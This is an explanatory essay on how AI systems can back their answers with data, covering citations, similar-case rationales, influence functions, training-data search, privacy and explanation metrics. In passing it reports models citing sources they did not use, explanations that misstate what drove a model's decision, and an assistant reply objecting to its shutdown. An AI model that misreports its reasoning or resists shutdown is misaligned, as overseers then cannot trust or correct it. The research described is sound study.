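These results are encouraging for the manager, who could see from a similar panel that 400 is the average of 280, 340 and 580. But Law and colleagues measured ratings, not decisions, and each panel explained a single figure. Their fact-checking tool also marks wrong claims in red, which could lower people's ratings even if they ignored the calculation.

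### The time it takes

Suppose the manager checked her three hundred orders at the speeds and error rates that Irons and colleagues recorded. With explanations, she would finish in a little over two hours and approve about 54 of the 90 wrong orders. With short passages, she would need two and three-quarter hours and approve about 17. She would also reject about 33 correct orders, compared with four when she had explanations, and would then work those out by hand unnecessarily. With full documents, she would need nearly four hours, approve 24 wrong orders and reject 19 correct ones.

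Her real figures would differ because stock orders are different from news articles. But the example shows why a busy person might prefer the explanations, and why passages are a good compromise when a wrong order is much worse than a needless check.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI at least once a month. Nearly all said they checked its answers some of the time, but only 14 said they always did. In separate interviews with eight AI users, one woman said she probably wouldn't use a link if she were in a rush, because of the "extra work". The interviewees preferred short excerpts attached to particular claims, which take less effort to check.

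### Evidence that people misread

Seeing the evidence may not help people who can't interpret it. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, watched 20 people with no training in data analysis use ChatGPT to make charts from data about films or cars. Of the 178 charts, 22 were unusable and another 20 were hard to get anything from. Many of the others had faults such as missing units or an axis that did not start at zero. Participants were still fairly satisfied, with an average rating of 3.93 out of 5. In 60 sessions, Lee and colleagues recorded only three attempts to verify the data.

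Participants also wrote down what they had learned from the charts, and 11 of these conclusions were false. Participants had drawn all 11 themselves rather than taking them from ChatGPT's text, and ten came from charts with evident flaws. An expert might have noticed that something was wrong, but these participants could only check ChatGPT's account of the data against a chart that ChatGPT had also made.

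In one pair of sessions, two people asked about film budgets and earnings over time and received almost identical line charts with opposite trends. Both were correct, but one showed the average for each year and the other showed the total. The compost figures could mislead the new colleague in the same way. If two warehouses sold 300 units each last March and three sell 250 each this March, total sales have risen from 600 to 750 while sales per warehouse have fallen. A chart labelled "March sales" could show either, and he would need to know which one to use for a single warehouse.

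Lee's participants were all between 18 and 30, and the study had no comparison group of experts, so it doesn't show how much training would have helped.

Numbers can also persuade people who cannot check them. *Show me the evidence* did not name the sources of its documents, so that participants' opinions of particular outlets would not affect the results. Some participants looked for other signs of quality, often statistics. One usually sided with the AI "if the evidence had actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although participants could not tell whether the sources were respectable.

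This complicates the case for replacing "based on historical patterns" with figures. The line "280, 340 and 580 sold in the last three Marches" would be just as convincing if the program had taken the numbers from the wrong warehouse. In Kim's example of Brazil, though, the two population figures revealed the error. Figures help when the reader can compare them with the answer or with something she already knows. Otherwise they may only make the answer look better researched.

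### Citations that reassure without supporting the claim

Every link in Kim's experiment led to a real and relevant page. Many links outside the laboratory do not, and a reader who never clicks cannot tell which ones do. Several of Kim's participants said that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources.

The largest body of evidence on this comes from *Search Arena*, by Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025). They ran a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the answer they preferred, collecting about 12,000 votes in seven weeks. They then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning the vote, where zero means no association. Answers with more citations tended to win, with an estimate of 0.209.

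For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was supposed to support. Winning votes were associated with citations that supported their claims (0.285) and almost as strongly with citations to irrelevant pages (0.273). The gap would probably be much larger if voters had been reading the cited pages.

These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues say, and people can vote for an answer without believing it. Longer answers won more votes, and someone may prefer a longer answer because it covers more ground, while its extra sentences bring extra citations, good and bad. The result shows that irrelevant citations did not put voters off, which is worrying, but it doesn't prove that those citations persuaded anyone.

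Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked people which of two AI responses they found more trustworthy. Showing sources raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation tested, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored the sources. The responses people trusted were not always the better ones.

Warren and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a larger experiment. They showed 5,151 people one screenshot each of a chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had small source icons under the answer that people couldn't open. People trusted these answers slightly more than answers with a confidence percentage, but not clearly more than answers with no label. They were poor at spotting errors whatever the label. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of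 right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63, even though one of the wrong answers gave five times the correct starting dose.

The difference may arise because Miroyan's voters and Łajewska and Balog's participants saw two responses side by side, so they could notice that one had more sources. Warren's participants saw only one response, and Warren and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison might have produced stronger preferences. If so, unsupportive citations would do most of their harm when people choose between products, and less when they read one answer from a system they already use.

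That would give developers a poor incentive. A company whose assistant attaches a link to every order might win customers from a competitor that provides no links, even if the links lead to the wrong records. A developer who prints the sales figures beside the order takes a greater risk, because the manager will see them without clicking and may notice that they are for another brand of compost.

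## Methods for linking an answer to its data

A program has to find the right records before a developer can show them beside an answer. It might search for similar past cases, retrieve documents and cite them, estimate which training examples shaped the model, or look for the answer's wording in the training text. All of these methods return real data, but whether the data supports the answer is a separate question from whether it helped produce the answer.

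### Similar past cases

"Based on similar cases" is probably the easiest generic rationale to improve, because the developer can show the cases. Suppose a company services 10,000 packing machines in other firms' factories, and its software warns an engineer that one of them will probably fail within 30 days. The program compares the machine's running hours, vibration and temperature with past records of the same measurements, each labeled with whether that machine failed in the following 30 days. It computes a distance, a number for how much the machine differs from each record, and counts the failures among the 25 nearest records.

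Say that 19 of the 25 failed, or 76%. Twenty-five is a small sample, so the program should also give a range. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.76, n is 25, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which gives a range of about 57% to 89%. Only 6% of all machines fail in a 30-day period, so even the bottom of the range is more than nine times the usual rate. The interval would be too narrow if several of the 25 records described the same machine in successive weeks, because those records would not be independent.

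The engineer can open the 25 records and judge whether they resemble her machine. Whether the records also explain the warning depends on how the software makes its predictions. If it counts failures among the nearest records, a rationale that cites those records is faithful. If a neural network made the prediction and a separate program looked up the records, they are evidence about the machine but not about the network.

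Much depends on the distance. Suppose the program uses only running hours and vibration, and combines them by squaring the differences, adding them and taking the square root:

| | Running hours | Vibration (mm/s) | Distance in raw units | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This machine | 9,000 | 7 | | |
| Record A | 9,050 | 2 | 50.2 | 2.5 |
| Record B | 9,400 | 7 | 400 | 0.2 |

In raw units, record A is much nearer, although that machine hardly vibrated. Record B is nearer in the last column, which divides each difference by a typical spread (2,000 hours and 2 mm/s). Neither scale is the correct one, but a search could return entirely different sets of 25 machines depending on which it used, and both sets would count as "similar".

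A developer who tries enough definitions of similarity will find a pattern even where none exists. If 25 machines have nothing in common and each has a 6% chance of failing, four or more will fail about 6% of the time. A failure rate of at least 16% looks alarming beside the expected 6%. After trying 20 unrelated definitions, the developer has about a 71% chance of finding at least one such group.

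Nineteen failures in 25 are far too many to arise that way, but a mistake about timing could produce them. Suppose the distance includes the number of engineer visits in the month. Machines that broke down had visits because they broke down, so a healthy machine that had two visits for a routine upgrade will match many machines that failed. The program should compare machines only on what the company knew before the 30 days began.

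A failure rate can mislead if the engineer doesn't know how long a period it measures or which years the records cover. At a steady risk of 6% a month, about 52% of all machines will fail within a year, so a 76% failure rate is much less striking over one year than over 30 days. If 14 of the 19 failures came from one summer in which a supplier shipped faulty bearings, and the company has since replaced all of those bearings, the useful count is 5 of the other 11, or 45%, with an interval of about 21% to 72%. The machine still looks risky, but the engineer might reasonably inspect it on Monday instead of stopping the line tonight.

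### Retrieval with citations

When the evidence is text, such as a manual or a contract, a retrieval system searches for passages instead of cases. A program cuts the documents into short passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, it scores every passage against the question, often with BM25, a long-established formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. It numbers the few highest-scoring passages and copies them into the language model's prompt, with an instruction to answer from them and end each sentence with the number of its source. The program then turns the numbers in the answer into links.

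A reader can open the cited passage and compare it with the sentence, but the search may have missed the right document, or the passage may be on the right topic without supporting the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links and relevant pages can hide factual failures of this kind. If the model writes the web address itself, the page may not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of fabricated addresses at 3% to 13%. The developer can prevent fabricated addresses by having the program copy them from its own index.

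A system can also write the answer first and find sources for it afterwards. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared this method with citing during writing on four datasets. Human checkers found every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, and in 69% of those with citations added during writing. A system that adds citations afterwards can draw on the whole draft. But the two groups of systems also used different techniques, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

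A model can write an answer from what it learned in training and then cite whichever passage looks closest. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They distinguish a correct citation, which supports the sentence, from a faithful one, which the model used to write it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for post-rationalization by adding words from a model's answer to a different passage. In one case, a model given five passages answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

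The citation moved to the planted passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one in seven, though pooling the three sets gives a figure closer to one in eight. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding right answers did no better. All four models were small, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Wallat and colleagues had reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they used a much larger model and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, so the figures are hard to compare.

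I am wary of reading either rate as the share of ordinary citations that are false. Once the cartoon summary contains "Heath Ledger plays the", citing it is careless but not absurd. The test shows how easily matching words lead a model to cite a text. It can also miss false citations, because a model that keeps citing the Ledger article may still have drawn the answer from its training.

In one control, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited such passages in 100% of cases before the words were planted and in 79% to 90% of cases afterward. Without the earlier rate for comparison, the later one would look like overwhelming evidence of post-rationalization, and the researchers could have drawn the opposite of the right conclusion.

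*ContextCite* (2024) describes a more direct test of what an answer relied on. The program removes different sentences from the supplied documents, measures the effect on the model's response, and fits a simple formula that estimates each sentence's contribution. This takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. The test can fail when several sentences contain the same fact, because removing one of them changes nothing. It can also find no source for "He is 34 years old" if the age follows from an earlier sentence in the answer itself. If the model had already learned the fact, the test will correctly show that it did not rely on the document, even though the document supports the claim.

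An unfaithful citation, meaning one to a document the model didn't use, can mislead whoever maintains the system even when the document supports the answer. For example, if they delete an outdated manual because the answers cite it, the answers will stay the same if the model never used that manual.

### How influence functions work

Deleting a manual does nothing to what a model learned in training. Training-data attribution methods estimate which training examples contributed to a model's output. The obvious way to find out is to remove an example, train the model again and compare, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a formula from statistics that estimates the result without retraining:

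I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here z is the training example, z_test is the case to explain, θ̂ is the model's parameters after training, and L is the loss, a number for how wrong the model is on an example. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, so ∇L(z, θ̂) describes how strongly, and in which direction, the training example pulls on the parameters. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around θ̂, and therefore how much the rest of the data limit that pull. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull into a movement of the parameters. The first gradient, ∇L(z_test, θ̂), then converts that movement into a change in the loss on the case to explain. The ᵀ indicates how to multiply the lists of numbers, and the minus sign reflects that training moves parameters in the direction that reduces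 the loss.

The result, I, is the rate at which the loss on z_test rises as z gets slightly more weight in training. A positive value means z made the model worse on z_test. Removing z from the n training examples lowers its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in the loss is −I/n.

Suppose a model of the compost sales has one parameter, its forecast for every March, and its loss is half the squared error. Trained on the three Marches, with sales of 280, 340 and 580 (the half-price March), it forecasts their average, 400. If 300 units then sell, the gradient for that outcome is 400 − 300 = 100, the gradient for the half-price March is 400 − 580 = −180, and H is 1. The influence of the half-price March is therefore −100 × 1 × (−180) = 18,000. The positive value means that March made the forecast worse, and leaving it out should lower the loss by 18,000/3 = 6,000.

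Retraining without that record gives a forecast of 310 and reduces the loss from 5,000 to 50, a change of −4,950. The formula gave the right record but overestimated the change, because it is an approximation for small changes and removing this record took out a third of the data. With thousands of records, removing one would be a much smaller change, and the estimate would usually be much closer.

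The formula also assumes that training has found the lowest possible loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. Both assumptions hold for simple models. When Koh and Liang removed images from the training data of a simple classifier of handwritten digits and retrained it, the resulting changes closely matched the formula's predictions. They also showed that influence differs from similarity. One training image of a 7 made the classifier less confident that another 7 was a 7, because the classifier treated the two images as very different. A search for similar cases would have missed this effect.

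### Tracing a language model's training data

Large language models break both assumptions, and H is far too big to compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used an approximation of H called EK-FAC to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about bishops and coalition politics. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave.

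This is suggestive, but Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training text and did not cover the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also warn that influence functions in neural networks match the results of retraining poorly and instead approximate a more local change around the trained parameters.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million passages used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, and the index takes up 87 terabytes. For 51.5% of the facts tested, at least one of the ten passages TrackStar ranked most influential stated the fact, compared with 84.5% for BM25, a plain word search. But when the model was trained for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's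 passages raised the probability of the right answer about two and a half times as much as BM25's.

The passages that most influence the model often don't state the fact in its answer. When the model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", the most influential passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. The passage doesn't tell a reader where Shumye died, but it is a good reason to distrust the model about people whose place of death is harder to guess.

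*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to remove the relevant text and check whether the model had learned from it. The researchers trained one small model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical feature, then kept the test questions that only the first model got right. If influence functions work, they should rank the removed sentences highly for those questions. For sentences of the form "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the feature. Facts were much harder to trace. With the most consistent method overall, only 19% of the top ten sentences for facts learned from Wikipedia mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France, and another 66% mentioned only one.

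Attribution methods also find fewer of the right documents when many documents state the same fact, which makes patterns harder to trace. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts so that they knew exactly which documents it had learned from. When each fact appeared in one document, a method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents. When each fact appeared in 50 documents, TRAK recovered fewer than 10%, and EK-FAC's recovery rate fell from 70% to 45%.

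Part of the problem is the usual loss. Its gradient for each word includes the factor (1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gave that word. Once the model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 and the gradient almost vanishes, even for the words that state the fact. Averaging over the whole document then obscures the signal that remains. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. This raised the share of documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points, so some of the failures come from choices in the method that can be fixed.

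The accuracy of these estimates also depends on how closely the formula follows the training procedure. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ranked training examples by estimated influence and by the effect of actually leaving each one out of a single training step. They scored the agreement between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A version of the formula that accounted for the way modern models train scored 0.73 to 0.84 on GPT-2, an early language model, 0.28 to 0.67 on a newer model with a billion parameters, and 0.09 on one small image classifier. The older version scored lower in every case. *MAGIC* (2025) reports nearly perfect predictions of the effect of dropping a random 1% of the training data, but less accurate ones for dropping 20%, for the same reason that the compost estimate was too high.

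These methods require the model's parameters and training data, which most companies don't release. Outside researchers can use them on open models. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes two researchers who used influence functions to study where a model's social reasoning comes from. A customer who receives a list of influential passages can read them but can't check their scores. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

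Influence scores are too unreliable and indirect to give the warehouse manager a reason for the answer. They are more useful to a developer, because a list with even a few of the right records may reveal a half-price sale or a batch of faulty data.

### Finding the same words in the training data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) offers a much simpler kind of tracing for its own open models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data for stretches of a model's response that appear there word for word. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, about 23 for a typical response. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each, merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents by relevance. The search takes only about four and a half seconds because the developers sorted all the training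 text in advance, like entries in a dictionary.

If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user can open training documents that contain the same words and often follow a link to the original web page. She can be certain that the match exists, while an influence score doesn't give her that certainty. But Liu and colleagues state that the documents should not be treated as the cause of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. The model might have learned the fact from many other pages that word it differently, and the matching page might be wrong.

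Small changes in wording also make the source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace struggled to locate the source of longer pieces of code with renamed variables. The matches may also be in the wrong part of an answer. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same kind of search to a model's moral judgements, 86% of the matching text was in the model's preliminary reasoning and only about 1% was in the decision. The decision is the part that most needs a source, but it is short and so has little text to match.

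Searching for "based on historical patterns" would probably return thousands of documents. They would show where a model might have learned the phrase, but none would help the manager decide how much compost to order.

### When the data are private or secret

The machine company may not want to show the engineer 25 records from other customers' factories. It could give her only the count, but if she asks for it before and after the company adds one factory's record to the database, the difference may reveal whether that factory's machine failed.

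Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. It guarantees that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the company chooses ε. For a simple count with ε = 1, a standard method gives a figure within 3 of the true one about 95% of the time. The engineer might read "about 21 of 25" or "about 17 of 25" instead of 19, and would probably make the same decision. With only four similar machines, the noise could be as large as the count itself. The company also has to limit repeated questions, because someone who asked a hundred times could average out the noise. The engineer still has to trust that the company computed the number from real records.

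An auditor could check the counts for the engineer. The company gives the auditor the records, the definition of similarity and the program, and the auditor publishes a statement that the counts are right. The engineer can check who the auditor was, what the audit covered and when it took place. She can rely on the statement only as far as the auditor is competent and independent, and less if the company later changes the program.

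Cryptography can deal with the last of these problems. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that refuses a loan and has an incentive to give the applicant a reason she cannot contest. The bank first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them, so it cannot later switch models. When the applicant sends her details, the bank returns its decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets her verify that the bank ran the agreed procedure on the committed model, without revealing anything else about the model.

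LIME tests a model on random variations of a case, so a dishonest bank could try to pick convenient ones. To prevent this, ExpProof generates the variations from two random numbers, one from the bank and one from the applicant. It also takes advantage of the fact that checking a solution can be easier than finding one, which Fok and Weld illustrate with mazes. The proof only shows that the bank's formula is good enough, without repeating LIME's search for the best-fitting one. In tests on small neural networks, producing a proof with standard LIME took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. Proofs for models the size of current language models would be much harder to produce.

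Le Merrer and Trédan hoped that cryptography might one day prove that a stated reason is genuine. ExpProof does this in a narrow sense, by proving to the applicant that the bank used the same model for everyone and did not make up the explanation. The proof doesn't establish that the model is fair or accurate, that its training data were sound, or that LIME describes it well. A bank could use the classifier that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME and still produce a valid proof, because it would have run LIME as agreed.

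In principle, the machine company could use the same technique to prove that 19 of the 25 nearest records in a committed database show a failure. The proof would hold even if someone had typed the failures in by mistake.

### The least a pattern-based reason should state

None of this is necessary for most stock orders or maintenance warnings, where the company can simply print the relevant figures. Five items would cover most of what the methods above show to be easy to get wrong:

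| | Machine warning | Compost order |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Machines serviced by the company, matched on running hours, vibration and temperature | This warehouse's sales of this brand |
| Period | Readings from 2024 to 2026; failures within 30 days | The last three Marches |
| Count | 19 of 25 failed | 280, 340 and 580 units |
| Exceptions | Six kept running, four of them with new bearings | Last March was half-price |
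| Comparison rate | 6% of all machines fail in 30 days | Orders came within 50 units of sales in 17 of 24 months; repeating the previous year's sales would have done so in 11 |

The entry for records has to include the rule for choosing them, because a different distance would have retrieved different machines. A forecast has no obvious base rate, so the last row compares the assistant's accuracy with that of the simplest alternative.

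Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for product designers, also recommends naming the data sources and saying when something is missing. In its example, a running app should tell people that its evening routes don't take street lighting into account, instead of just telling them to be careful. The compost assistant could likewise say that it has no data on the rival garden centre that opened in November. If the shelf limit determined the order, the developer should print that too.

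Most of this fits in two lines: "19 of the 25 most similar machines failed within 30 days, against 6% of all machines (2024–2026). Four of the six that kept running had new bearings." The engineer can then check the bearings.

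## How the quality of an explanation is measured

The packing-machine company now has two versions of its warning, one that says "based on similar cases" and one that gives the count, the comparison rate and the exceptions. To compare them, the company could ask engineers which they prefer, test whether the software used what the warning names, check the figures against the records, or count how many breakdowns engineers prevent with each version. Researchers have measures for all of these, and a version that scores better on one can score worse on another.

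### Ratings

The easiest method is to ask people to rate the explanation. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. On the paper's Explanation Satisfaction Scale, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "This explanation of how the software works has sufficient detail". They also rate whether the explanation lets them judge when to trust the software and when not to.

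Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers which of nine draft statements belonged in the scale. They dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, that many found confusing. The answers were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 out of a possible 1, so people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. This suggests that the statements measure a single thing, but it could be a general liking for the explanation.

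To check whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones, researchers had eight volunteers rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance. But the bad explanations contained irrelevant details and false statements, whereas an empty reason such as "based on similar cases" is short, relevant and often true. The study therefore did not test whether the scale can detect empty reasons. When Shymanski and colleagues tested this with similar questions, people were as satisfied with the agent that gave empty reasons as with the one that gave useful ones.

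The engineer knows whether a warning seems clear to her, but she can't rate what it leaves out. Her rating would be the same if the program took its 25 machines from the wrong database. When she rates the statement about knowing when to trust the software, she is reporting an ability that researchers could test directly by showing her 20 warnings and counting how many of the wrong ones she rejects.

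Asking people to rate an explanation on more qualities may not measure it much better. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), the average ratings of 30 explanations for trust, fairness, completeness and other qualities were mostly positively correlated. Good explanations may be good in every way, but people may also rate an explanation highly on every quality because they like it.

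Ratings have some value as a measure of explanation quality. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions with an AI's help, and found that people who rated the AI as more explainable also answered more questions correctly. However, participants saw the right answer and their running score after each question, so those who knew they were doing well may have rated the AI more generously. Silva and colleagues also point out that experts chose the statements in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and that the scale was not designed for untrained users.

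### Removing what the reason cites

A test of faithfulness has to examine the system instead of the reader. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, propose two scores for explanations that highlight part of a model's input:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the full input, r is the highlighted part, and m is the probability that the model gives to its original answer.

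Suppose a neural network gives a packing machine a 0.90 probability of failing, and the warning cites the machine's vibration reading. Without that reading the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. With only that reading it is 0.82, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because the probability should fall little when the model has only the cited data. These scores suggest that the prediction depended mostly on the vibration reading.

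The scores mean little without a baseline, so DeYoung and colleagues also computed them for randomly chosen words. On film reviews, random words scored 0.058 for comprehensiveness and the words LIME chose scored 0.187. On a dataset of very short texts, random words scored 0.081. A score of 0.07 would therefore be slightly better than chance for the film reviews but slightly worse than chance for the short texts.

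The film reviews also show that one explanation method can be more plausible than another but less faithful. A method that uses the model's attention weights matched the passages people had marked as important better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But its comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.129, so the passages it highlighted apparently had less influence on the model.

Removing an input to see whether the model relied on it can give misleading results. The program has to replace the vibration reading with something, and a zero might suggest that the machine is switched off. If two sensors measure nearly the same vibration, removing one may change nothing even though the model relied on both. DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question, and Silva and colleagues complain that nobody has thoroughly tested such automatic scores against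 human understanding.

The test cannot be run on "based on historical patterns" because the phrase doesn't identify any input to remove. If the phrase refers to the entire sales history, keeping only the cited part means keeping everything, which gives a perfect sufficiency score of 0, and removing it leaves the model with no data. A random selection of the same size would also contain everything and get the same scores, so the phrase would do no better than chance.

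### Predicting what the system will do

Another measure is whether an explanation helps someone predict the system's answers, a property called simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the reader sees an input and an explanation and predicts the answer. In counterfactual simulation, the reader also sees the answer and predicts what the system would answer if the input were different.

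Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give an example of the counterfactual test in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. A model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about eagles was right. The language models of the time often failed this test, and readers could not predict the models' answers any better from the more plausible explanations.

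Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers correctly predict 80% of a model's answers without its explanations and 86% with them, the explanations have removed 30% of the errors, a gain of 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. A gain of 0 means the explanations do not help, and a negative gain means they mislead.

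Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model made yes-or-no judgements, for example about whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Five other language models predicted its judgements on cases from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. Every model's explanations improved these predictions, with gains between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

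The average doesn't show that about 6% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked at unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations, where nobody knows the cause in advance. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts. An investigating model proposed that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. When the names were changed to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts. Karvonen and colleagues found many such explanations compelling, but didn't treat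 them as correct, since they might miss other causes. They used only the measured effects of the edits as their standard.

They then gave another model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not improve its predictions over the conversation alone. Descriptions from one tool, the natural language autoencoder, usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. These results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, who tested explanations that the models themselves wrote, on cases with a short list of known features.

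Simulatability is harder to measure when the system writes free text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a news summariser whose explanation is that a summary should include the key event. A reader can predict that its summary of an article on the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the wording. A test therefore has to score the content the reader can reasonably expect.

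Another, more basic limit of the measure is that a predictable system can be wrong. An assistant that orders 400 units of everything is perfectly predictable once it explains its rule, even though the rule is terrible. By contrast, the explanation "Based on historical patterns" would have zero gain, because it would not help the manager predict whether the order would fall if last March had been an ordinary month.

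### Whether sources support the claims

When a system cites documents, a checker can open them. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define two measures for this:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Suppose an answer contains four statements and five citations. The citations fully support three of the statements, and the fourth has no citation. Three of the citations support their statements, and the other two lead to irrelevant pages. Recall is the share of statements that are fully supported, which is 3/4, or 75%. Precision is the share of citations that support their statements, which is 3/5, or 60%. A system could raise its recall by citing every page it can find, but its precision would fall sharply.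 If two sources each support only part of a statement but together support all of it, both count towards precision.

Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check answers from four search engines of early 2023, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less precise citations. The researchers suspect that engines that copied closely from web pages cited them accurately, but often copied material that didn't answer the question.

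Those systems are now old, but newer ones still often cite sources that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* tested 14 models on research questions in 2026. For the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but only 39% to 77% of the citations supported the facts attributed to them. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4.

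Other tests give higher or lower figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that citation accuracy on a 2025 benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The questions and scoring rules differ, so these figures don't show that citations got worse in a year. *Cited but Not Verified*, for example, applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which is strict if the citation was meant only for the last sentence.

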